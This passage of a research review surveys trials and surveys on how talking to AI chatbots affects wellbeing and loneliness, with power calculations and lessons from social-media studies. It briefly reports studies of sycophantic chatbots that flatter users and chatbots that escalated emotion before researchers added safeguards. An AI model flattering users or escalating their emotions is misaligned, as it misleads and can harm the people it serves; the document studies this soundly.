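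About 76% of participants who discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who talked about hobbies, where advice also came up. Participants reported following trivial and consequential advice at similar rates. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question scored lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had talked about hobbies (−0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had nearly disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). An immediate measurement alone would have made the personal conversations look worse than they turned out to be. Sycophancy creates the opposite error, making conversations look better at first than they turn out to be, so a forecaster cannot correct immediate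 reactions by marking them all down.

Averages can hide harm to individuals, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted participants whose symptoms of depression or anxiety got clearly worse or passed the clinical cut-off. This happened to about 6% to 8% of participants in every condition, including the hobby group, which gives little reason to attribute those cases to the advice.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But this difference was slightly larger, at 0.17, among people who had only talked about hobbies. Someone who is ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

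### Chatbots that know the user

Three of the trials varied how much information the chatbot had about the person. A chatbot with more information about someone's history might become a closer companion or give better advice, but there is little evidence for either.

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, some chatbots received the user's personal details and questionnaire answers. This raised the share of people who followed the advice from 74% to 78% and improved wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05, but these people were still no better off than the hobby group. Kirk and colleagues found that when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, people saw it as slightly more like a friend, but their health was not affected.

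*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial that mainly tested the effects of a chatbot knowing personal information about its user. On five consecutive days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered previous sessions, another's had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information. People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or increase their regret about sharing information.

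Closeness rose steadily over the five days, by about the same amount in all three groups. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every participant talked to a chatbot and answered the same questions each day, so the rise could also have come from being asked repeatedly how close they felt.

Unexpectedly, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or remembered earlier sessions, felt less comfortable asking humans for advice after the five days than before. People whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The difference between this group and the group without personalisation was statistically significant for experts (0.29 SD) but not quite for friends (0.25 SD). The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute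 for a friend. The study measured many outcomes and found only a few differences, so this result could easily be due to chance.

The researchers in these trials also had to protect their participants, so they tested safer chatbots than the ones in the case reports of delusions. In a pilot by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbots sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to stop it. Luettgau and colleagues used a second model to check every reply and replace any that might be harmful. Without this check, about 1% of participants would have received such a reply. The null results are reassuring about brief use of supervised chatbots by paid volunteers, but they are weak evidence about the effects of talking to an unsupervised chatbot all night.

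### How many people a small effect requires

Several of these trials could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.06 SD that Kirk and colleagues found. Suppose that researchers compare two groups of *n* people each, and measure the difference, *d*, in standard deviations. Chance alone makes the difference vary from one trial to the next, with a typical error of √(2/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times this error. (A result must exceed 1.96 errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 provides the 80% chance.) Rearranging gives:

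n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (*d*), so halving the effect quadruples that number. Each group needs about 400 people to detect an effect of 0.20 SD and about 4,400 to detect one of 0.06 SD.

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure everyone at the start. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that were already there, and adjusting for starting scores removes that part. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so each group needs about 1,600 people instead of 4,400.

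The table shows the smallest effect that each trial would have an 80% chance of detecting, calculated with the same formula. The calculation ignores dropouts and corrections for testing many outcomes, both of which make effects harder to detect.

| Comparison | People per group | Without starting scores | With starting scores (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, emotional or political topics | about 1,000 | 0.13 SD | 0.08 SD |
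| Luettgau and colleagues, personal question or hobbies | about 2,050 and 250 | 0.19 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic or neutral | about 340 | 0.22 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Akbulut and colleagues, personalised or not | about 330 | 0.22 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Fang and colleagues, one kind of conversation or another | about 330 | 0.22 SD | 0.13 SD |

The trial by Fang and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the one by Kirk and colleagues. If personal topics worsened wellbeing by 0.06 SD in both trials, the smaller one would usually fail to detect it. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD, five times as large.

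Even the trial by Kirk and colleagues was slightly too small for the effect it found. Judging by its confidence interval, it had about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06 SD. Because an estimate had to reach about 0.05 SD to be significant, the trial would usually have missed a true effect of 0.03 SD, and any significant estimate would have exaggerated it. The true effect could well be smaller than 0.06 SD, and a second trial of the same design might not detect it.

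Researchers need even more people to learn whom a chatbot harms. Suppose half of the participants are lonely, and the researchers want to know whether emotional conversations affect them differently from the rest. Comparing two effects, each measured in only half the sample, takes four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size in the whole sample. Detecting a difference of 0.06 SD would take about 6,400 people per group, even with good starting scores, and would test only one characteristic.

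## Trials and surveys that compare using chatbots with not using them

Most of the trials described so far gave nearly everyone a chatbot. They can show whether one style or topic of conversation leaves people better off than another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. To study this, researchers have asked some people to start talking to AI, paid others to stop, and followed people who decided for themselves whether to use it. Most of these studies measure loneliness, partly because technology companies have promoted chatbots as a remedy for it.

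### A month of personal conversations

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report the largest experiment, which involved 12,365 adults in France in early 2026. They asked a random half to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual, which for some included talking to AI.

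*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the plan for the trial, sets out opposing predictions. Daily conversations with a chatbot might help people put their worries into words, or might keep them ruminating. They might also make people more willing to see friends and family, or might replace that contact. The last possibility is a form of displacement, in which chatbot use takes up time that people would otherwise spend socializing, sleeping or doing other things.

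The results supported the pessimistic predictions. After a month, the conversation group was lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, had a more depressed mood, and ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). Yet they rated their conversations with AI as pleasant, more so than the control group did.

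A statistically significant result in such a large trial may still reflect a small effect. A trial with about 6,200 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD (using the formula n ≈ 16/d²), even without adjusting for starting scores.

It is also unclear what caused the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. The solitary dinners fit this idea, but the researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether people who ruminated more had fared worse. The control group had no daily task. People who spent a month writing about their worries in a diary might have ended up just as lonely, in which case the cause would be the daily attention to personal matters and not the AI.

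### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study the effect of chatbots by having people who already use them stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

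Loneliness fell by 0.099 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19). The two-week group also saw other people in person 0.18 SD more often and felt 0.10 SD more supported. Their working hours did not detectably differ, and their mood and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

These participants had mostly not been using AI for company. About 84% said that productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that AI displaces social contact in a less obvious way, by replacing the small requests for help that bring people into contact. For example, someone who can't ask ChatGPT for a recipe might call their mother, and the conversation may move on to other subjects.

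When the researchers grouped participants' written accounts of how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 42% reported little or no change.

Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 SD (p = 0.016, which implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30). By then everyone could use AI again. The two-week group said they were still using it less, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no clear difference, so it is unclear why their loneliness stayed lower.

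Uneven dropout is one reason for caution. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If those who left the one-day group mostly had busy social lives, the people who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for the dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured.

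Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has gone without AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The two-week group earned a bonus of $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. The study was also small for the effect it found. Zhao and colleagues had planned to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and an estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant, so the true effect could well be smaller than the estimated 0.099.

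The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they had been using AI. This is one positive result out of two characteristics tested. If other researchers confirm it, a forecaster would learn more from how long someone has been using AI than from how heavily they use it.

### A stranger, a diary and a word game

The French trial compared talking to AI with carrying on as usual. Two smaller trials gave the comparison group a different daily task, which makes it easier to separate the chatbot's effect from that of having a daily task.

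For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 first-term university students. For two weeks, one group texted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be consistently supportive. Another group texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. All three groups completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15.

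Students who talked to a chatbot named Sam reported less negative mood than students who kept a journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But only the students who texted with another student were less lonely after two weeks. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so empathetic text was not enough to reduce loneliness.

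The other student may have helped mainly because they could become a friend. Participants could keep using their chat rooms for a week after the study, and the share who did was more than twice as high with a human partner as with Sam, as Metko notes in a summary of the research. The human pairs had also met briefly in person, and most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*. A chatbot might do more for people who are lonelier or who have no classmates to text.

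In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to text with a companion chatbot or play text-based word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, but the study didn't randomize how humanlike the chatbot seemed to them, so this link may not be causal.

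Neither trial contradicts the French one, because neither could have reliably detected a small effect. With about 100 people per group, the trial by Li and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 SD, or 0.24 SD if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8. The equivalent figures for Guingrich and Graziano's trial are 0.42 and 0.25 SD. If chatbots made people lonelier by 0.1 SD, both trials would usually have missed it.

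### When lonely people choose chatbots

Surveys can follow people for longer than most experiments, but the people surveyed choose whether to use a chatbot, and lonely people have more reason to use one. CRÉDOC, a French research centre that studies living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or relational purposes feel lonely often or always, compared with 18% of everyone else. It also found that 17% of people with four or five complaints, such as insomnia and depression, use AI this way, compared with 6% of people with none.

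A gap in loneliness that large could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 15% of the lonely people use a chatbot for company, compared with 5% of the others. Then 30 lonely people and 40 others use one, so 43% of the 70 users are lonely, compared with 18% of the 930 non-users. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect (loneliness) is really the cause of the chatbot use.

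Panel studies try to deal with this by looking at what comes first. In the simplest version, a lagged model predicts each person's loneliness at the next survey from their loneliness and chatbot use at this one:

loneliness next time = a + b × loneliness now + c × chatbot use now

Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from the data. The important one is *c*, which is positive if, among people who are equally lonely now, heavier chatbot users are lonelier at the next survey than lighter users. A second equation predicts later chatbot use from earlier loneliness, so researchers can compare how strongly each predicts the other.

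This would solve the problem in the example above if the survey measured loneliness perfectly, but real questionnaires don't. Suppose that people's true loneliness never changes, that chatbots have no effect on it, and that it has a correlation of 0.3 with chatbot use. If people's answers are so noisy that scores from two surveys correlate at only 0.6, the model will wrongly estimate that one SD more chatbot use raises later loneliness by about 0.10 SD. This happens because the model compares people who said they were equally lonely, and among them the heavier users were, on average, lonelier all along. With a better questionnaire, whose scores correlate at 0.9, the false effect shrinks to about 0.03 SD.

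For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed a panel of more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. Increased use of chatbots for social purposes predicted increased emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a later decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, although people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

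This difference could come from noise in the single question, even if the chatbots had no effect. Or the two measures may capture different things, since someone could start to feel emotionally cut off months before their wider sense of connection changed. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer because it appeared with both measures.

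*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study surveyed participants four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. Between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially at any one time.

Researchers can strengthen a lagged model by estimating each person's usual level of loneliness and chatbot use. They can then test whether someone who has used a chatbot more than they usually do is lonelier than usual at the next survey. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a shy temperament. But the model needs a lot of data and sometimes can't be fitted, as happened in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a panel study with three surveys. In the study's simpler lagged model, students who felt more supported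 by AI were later less lonely but also more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

Even the stronger model can't rule out causes that change over time, such as losing a partner or gradually losing touch with friends. Folk and Dunn asked about some events of this kind, including break-ups and moving home, but gradually losing touch is harder to measure with a questionnaire. Break-ups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

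The time between surveys also limits which effects a lagged model can detect. With four months between surveys, an effect that appears within days and fades within weeks will barely show up in the data.

### Companion users and time with people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement among users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented personas such as fictional characters and romantic partners. They surveyed 1,182 users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for companionship a year later, even after adjustment for how they used them initially.

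At the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. People who spent one SD more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 SD higher. Multiplying these two figures gives the researchers' proposed displacement effect, about 0.02 SD lower wellbeing for each additional SD of use. The rest of the link between use and wellbeing was not statistically significant.

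Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with current chatbot use and wellbeing, so the order of events is unclear. Someone who had moved to a new city that spring would probably see fewer people, feel worse and talk to chatbots more. This would fit the displacement theory even if chatbots had not reduced their time with other people. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, once the model took account of starting wellbeing and current use.

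Dropout is also a concern because 63% of the original participants did not return. Most of them had left the recruitment website, but heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were also less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this as far as their data allowed.

The experiments are better evidence that AI use displaces time with other people. People in France who talked to AI every day ate alone more often, and Americans who gave up AI saw other people more often. Neither result depends on who chose to use a chatbot. However, the sycophantic chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did not reduce time spent with others compared with a neutral one. If displacement happens, it may have more to do with using AI at all than with how agreeable the AI is.

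### Evidence that chatbots help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after a session with a companion chatbot. The session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study that 922 people completed, participants talked to a chatbot for about 15 minutes a day. On four of the seven days, they were significantly less lonely after the conversation than a control group. Feeling heard by the chatbot explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did.

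People also underestimated how much the companion would reduce their loneliness. Users therefore don't always expect a chatbot's effects to be better than they are.

The researchers measured loneliness straight after each conversation, so the week-long study repeatedly measured a short-term effect. It shows that conversations still relieved loneliness at the end of the week, but not that people were less lonely the next morning.

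The evidence is stronger for chatbots that clinicians designed to treat a particular problem. In a 2025 trial, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on example therapy conversations. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. This 3.5-point difference is larger than the roughly two points that patients with depression tend to notice. The difference was 3.7 points at eight weeks, so Therabot also had a delayed benefit.

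Comparison with a waiting list favors Therabot, however, because people on the list know they are missing out on treatment and may put off looking for help elsewhere while they expect to get it soon. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which makes Therabot quite different from an ordinary chatbot. The trial shows that a supervised therapy chatbot can help people with symptoms, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the same people confide in a general-purpose one.

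Studies with no comparison group are much harder to interpret. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, new users of the Korean chatbot Luda Lee became less lonely within two weeks and less socially anxious within four. But people tend to try something new when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better a month later without it, an effect called regression to the mean. A four-week study of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental-health support, has the same problem because it also had no control group.

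### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from researchers measuring at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt minutes after a conversation, and Fréget and colleagues asked at the end of a month. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might feel less alone for an hour each evening and still see less of her friends by the end of the month. Nobody has yet shown this directly, which would require taking both measurements in one large trial.

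Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In the student trial, the chatbot did worse than another student but no worse than a journal. A chatbot that is better than a waiting list could still be worse than a friend. The choice of comparison can't explain the French result, though, because the control group there did nothing in particular and still fared better than the chatbot group.

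The type of chatbot and the people using it probably explain more of the difference between the French and Therabot trials' results. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve and a chatbot designed to treat them. The French participants were a broad sample of adults who chose their own AI tool, and many had no particular problem to solve. Discussing feelings with ChatGPT every day might help someone who is struggling but could plausibly do a contented person more harm than good. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare participants who were more and less lonely at the start, which would help test this.

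Whether people chose to use the chatbot affects what a result means as well as how reliable it is. The French trial estimates the effect of asking people to talk to AI daily, including people who would never have done so otherwise. The trial by Zhao and colleagues estimates what existing users gain by stopping, but only for those willing to stop for $40 a week. Neither trial measures the effect on someone who talks to a companion for hours each night and would refuse to give it up. The panel studies include such people, but can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of their reasons for using it.

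In the table, each result is relative to the comparison group, or to lighter users in the two panel studies.

| Study | Comparison | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues, 12,365 adults | Daily personal conversations with AI or usual behaviour | 28 days | Lonelier, less satisfied with life, more dinners alone |
| Zhao and colleagues, 625 ChatGPT users | Two weeks or one day without AI | 2 weeks, then 2 weeks of follow-up | Less lonely after giving up AI, by 0.10 SD and later 0.16 SD |
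| Li and colleagues, 296 students | Chatbot, unfamiliar student or journal | 2 weeks | Only the group texting a student became less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 183 people | Companion chatbot or word games | 21 days | No significant effect on social health |
| De Freitas and colleagues, 922 people | Companion chatbot or control group | 7 days | Less lonely just after talking, on four days of seven |
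| Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with symptoms | Therabot or waiting list | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks of follow-up | Depression improved by 3.5 points more, and later 3.7 |
| Folk and Dunn, 2,149 adults | More or less social chatbot use, by choice | 12 months | More emotional isolation, but no significant fall in social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues, 439 Character.AI users | More or less intense use, by choice | About 12 months | Less time with people and lower wellbeing at the second survey |

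## What research on social media and wellbeing shows about measuring such effects

Researchers who study chatbots are repeating, on a smaller scale, twenty years of work on social media. In both fields, the effects are small, users may have been unhappy to begin with, and companies hold the best data. Social media researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms do, but they have learned a good deal about which methods give misleading answers.

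### Surveys and the choices behind a correlation

Large surveys of teenagers contain dozens of questions about mood and several about screen use. A researcher relating the two has to decide which questions to use, how to combine them and what to adjust for. Many of these choices are defensible but lead to different results, and a researcher who tries several may report the most striking result.

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported the results of all the defensible analyses together, a method called specification-curve analysis. Orben explains in *Improving Transparency* how they applied it to two American surveys and one British one, with 355,358 adolescents in total.

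1. They listed the possible analyses. In the British survey, they could average any combination of 24 questions that adolescents answered about their wellbeing, or any combination of 25 that parents answered. They could use any of five measures of technology use or the average of all five, and could include control variables or leave them out. This makes (2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 analyses, or about 604 million, so they ran a selection of 20,004.
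2. For each analysis they calculated β, the difference in wellbeing (in SD) that goes with one SD more technology use. Sorting the results from lowest to highest produces the curve.
3. They checked whether chance could explain the curve. They removed the association from the data, drew 500 random samples from what was left and repeated all the analyses on each. None of the 500 had a median β as large as the real one.
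4. They ran the same analyses on other parts of teenagers' lives, such as sleep, bullying and eating potatoes, to put the size of β in context.

The median association (β) between technology use and wellbeing was −0.035 and −0.005 in the two American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. In one American survey, its association with wellbeing was only slightly stronger than that of eating potatoes, and in the British survey it was weaker than that of wearing glasses. Orben concluded that effects this small probably did not justify a change in policy.

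People often conclude too much from the famous comparison with potatoes. It shows that large surveys contain many small correlations that nobody would take as signs of harm, so another correlation of that size is poor evidence of harm. Such a correlation is also poor evidence of safety, because the effect behind it can be larger.

In 2022, researchers who suspected more harm re-ran the analysis on the same surveys. They separated social media from television and other screens, analyzed girls and boys separately, and dropped control variables that social media might affect. Among girls, the median β for social media was now between −0.11 and −0.24, a stronger association than for binge drinking.

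Much of this dispute is about the control variables. Orben and Przybylski adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school, among other things. In the British survey, including the controls shrank the median β from −0.068 to −0.005. If a girl stays up on Instagram, quarrels with her parents about it and starts to hate school, adjusting for both will hide part of the harm. But if she already hated school and went on Instagram to escape, leaving out the adjustment will make Instagram look like the cause of her unhappiness. Survey data from a single point in time can't distinguish these cases, however many teenagers take part.

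The percentage of variation explained is a poor guide to whether an effect matters. A β of −0.2 between girls' social media use and their wellbeing explains only 4% of the variation in wellbeing. But if wellbeing follows a bell curve and clinicians worry about anyone more than 1.5 SD below average, about 9% of girls whose use is one SD above average would fall below that threshold, compared with 4% of girls whose use is one SD below average. That difference would be a serious problem if social media use caused it.

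### Self-reported and logged use

Most of these surveys relied on people's own estimates of how much they used their devices. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 44 studies that had both estimates and logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two. In 49 comparisons of a group's average estimate with its average logged use, just three estimates were within 5% of the log. The rest were evenly split between too high and too low, so researchers can't correct the estimates by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

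Questionnaires about "problematic" use correlated less closely with logged use, at 0.25. They may still measure something important, such as how worried people are about their habits, but are a poor substitute for a record of time spent.

Random errors would make real associations look weaker. A true correlation of −0.10 would appear as about −0.04, and a study would need seven times as many people to detect it. But the errors may not be random. One of the researchers wrote in Flux that people in distress seem to estimate their use even less accurately. If unhappy people tend to overestimate, a survey will find a link between use and unhappiness even where there is none. Orben reports in *Discussion* that wellbeing correlated most negatively with estimates that adolescents made from memory, which are also the most common kind.

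### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. In a trial before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations on the final questionnaire, but the improvement in text-message surveys during the four weeks was not statistically significant.

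A much larger trial followed before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers randomly chose about a quarter of each group and offered them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to stay off for one week, so that everyone experienced quitting. Meta, which owns both platforms, deactivated the accounts and tracked who came back, but it could not block publication.

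Before and after the experiment, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. Six weeks without Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) compared with one week (95% confidence interval about 0.03 to 0.09). For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes in the study. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the effect was equivalent to about 4% of people moving up one step on a five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

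The Facebook estimate of 0.060 SD is about a fifth of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as mindfulness courses. It happens to match the difference that Kirk and colleagues found between emotional and political conversations with a chatbot, but it is more precise.

Seven earlier trials, none with more than 2,000 people, had found larger effects, averaging 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. The largest, 0.47 SD, came from a study of 140 people. Small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so early chatbot results, such as the benefit of giving up AI for two weeks, may also shrink in larger trials.

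The researchers also tracked app use on some participants' phones. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps. The trial therefore measured the effect of replacing Facebook or Instagram mostly with other phone use, and it provides little evidence about replacing them with offline activities such as spending time with friends.

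Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect from their own data as if they had not run an experiment, first by comparing heavier and lighter users and then by following the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed unpredictably from the experiment's and sometimes had the wrong sign. This matters for every panel study of chatbots, because panel studies also follow the same people over time.

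Even this trial has limits. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and they knew whether they were being paid for one week or six. An election is also an unusual time to measure mood. The estimated effect was larger for people more involved in politics, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### When a whole community changes

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) examined Facebook's arrival at American colleges. This came closer to showing what would happen if nobody had Facebook, which paying one person to leave it does not show. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times over the next two and a half years. The researchers combined the dates it opened at 775 colleges with a regular national survey of students' health.

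Braghieri and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose poor mental health rises by 0.10 SD at a college that has just got Facebook, and by 0.02 SD over the same months at a college still waiting for it. The second figure estimates how much it would have risen at the first college without Facebook, so the estimated effect is 0.08 SD. This works only if the two colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The researchers tested this assumption in several ways, including by comparing students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time.

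"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook worsened college students' mental health by 0.085 SD, equivalent to raising the share with depression from 25% to 27%. The effect seemed to grow with exposure over the observed period of up to about two and a half years. It was larger among students who lived off campus. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although drinking itself hardly changed. Both results fit the idea that Facebook made students compare their own lives with the flattering parts of other people's lives that they saw online.

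A platform's effect on a whole college can differ from the effect of one student quitting, because students affect each other. Suppose Facebook lowers each user's wellbeing by 0.05 SD through their own scrolling, and lowers everyone's by another 0.04 SD because friends go out less. A student who is paid to quit regains the 0.05, but still has friends who stay in. The control group's friends also stay in, so the 0.04 cancels out and the trial measures only 0.05. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook would give the full 0.09.

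The two methods could even show effects in opposite directions. If students organise their parties on Facebook, a student who leaves alone may become lonelier, although all of them might be happier if Facebook vanished. In a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. Deseret News (2026) reports that most of the students in one such sample wished that social media platforms did not exist. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses such "product traps" in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026).

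Subtracting 0.060 from 0.085 does not isolate the community effect, because the estimates come from different populations and periods. The 0.060 figure comes from adults in 2020, and the 0.085 figure comes from students in 2004 to 2006, when Facebook had few competitors and, for most of that time, no news feed. Properly separating the individual and community effects would take a trial that randomly assigned whole schools or towns.

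### What an average near zero can hide

Patti Valkenburg's group at the University of Amsterdam has tried to estimate the effect of social media on each adolescent separately. They message the same teenagers many times and compare each one's mood after more use with their mood after less, so, as in the stronger panel models of chatbot use, stable differences between people can't distort the result.

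| Study | Data | Felt or did worse | No change | Felt or did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues (2020) | Six messages a day for a week, passive use | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* | 387 adolescents, three weeks | 28% | 45% | 26% |

In the three-week study, the average effect of social media was close to zero, although more than half of the teenagers seemed to respond to it, either positively or negatively. Some of that variation must be noise. Each teenager answered about 90 times, so an individual correlation has a typical error of roughly 0.1. If social media affected nobody, and researchers counted every estimate beyond 0.05 in either direction as an effect, they would still classify about 32% of teenagers as harmed and 32% as helped. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence that people really differ, though statistical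 models can reduce this problem by pulling uncertain estimates towards the group average.

*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2026) analysed 44,211 diary entries that 479 adolescents wrote over 100 days. For 60% of them, social media use was associated with lower wellbeing, lower self-esteem and less closeness to friends. For 13.6%, it was associated with better scores on some of these measures and worse scores on others. The links were negative for TikTok, YouTube and Instagram but positive or absent for Snapchat and WhatsApp, which people use mainly to message friends.

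These diaries don't show what causes what, because a bad day at school may lead a teenager to spend the evening on TikTok. *From days to months* used the same kind of 100-day diary to look for delayed effects, and reports that the effect on stress accumulates over longer periods. If so, studies of single days underestimate it. But 100 days is only about three months, so each person provides very few monthly comparisons. Something else, such as approaching exams, could also raise both stress and phone use for weeks.

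### What people click on and what they want

Social media companies have long ranked posts by how likely people are to click, reply or share. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether this gives people what they want. They showed about 800 Twitter users posts the ranking algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm selected more posts that expressed political anger or hostility towards the other side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer the political posts it chose, which made them feel worse about their political opponents.

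People also use social media more than they mean to. When Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their future phone use, many did so and then used their phones less. From this and related evidence, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The figure depends on their economic model, but people would have had little reason to set limits if they were already using their phones only as much as they wanted.

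A developer who treats long conversations as a sign of a good chatbot could be mistaking engagement for what users want. Asking users directly is better but still incomplete. Milli and colleagues collected opinions straight after people read each post, so their alternative to clicks could miss later effects, much as a per-turn chatbot rating could. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced anger but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

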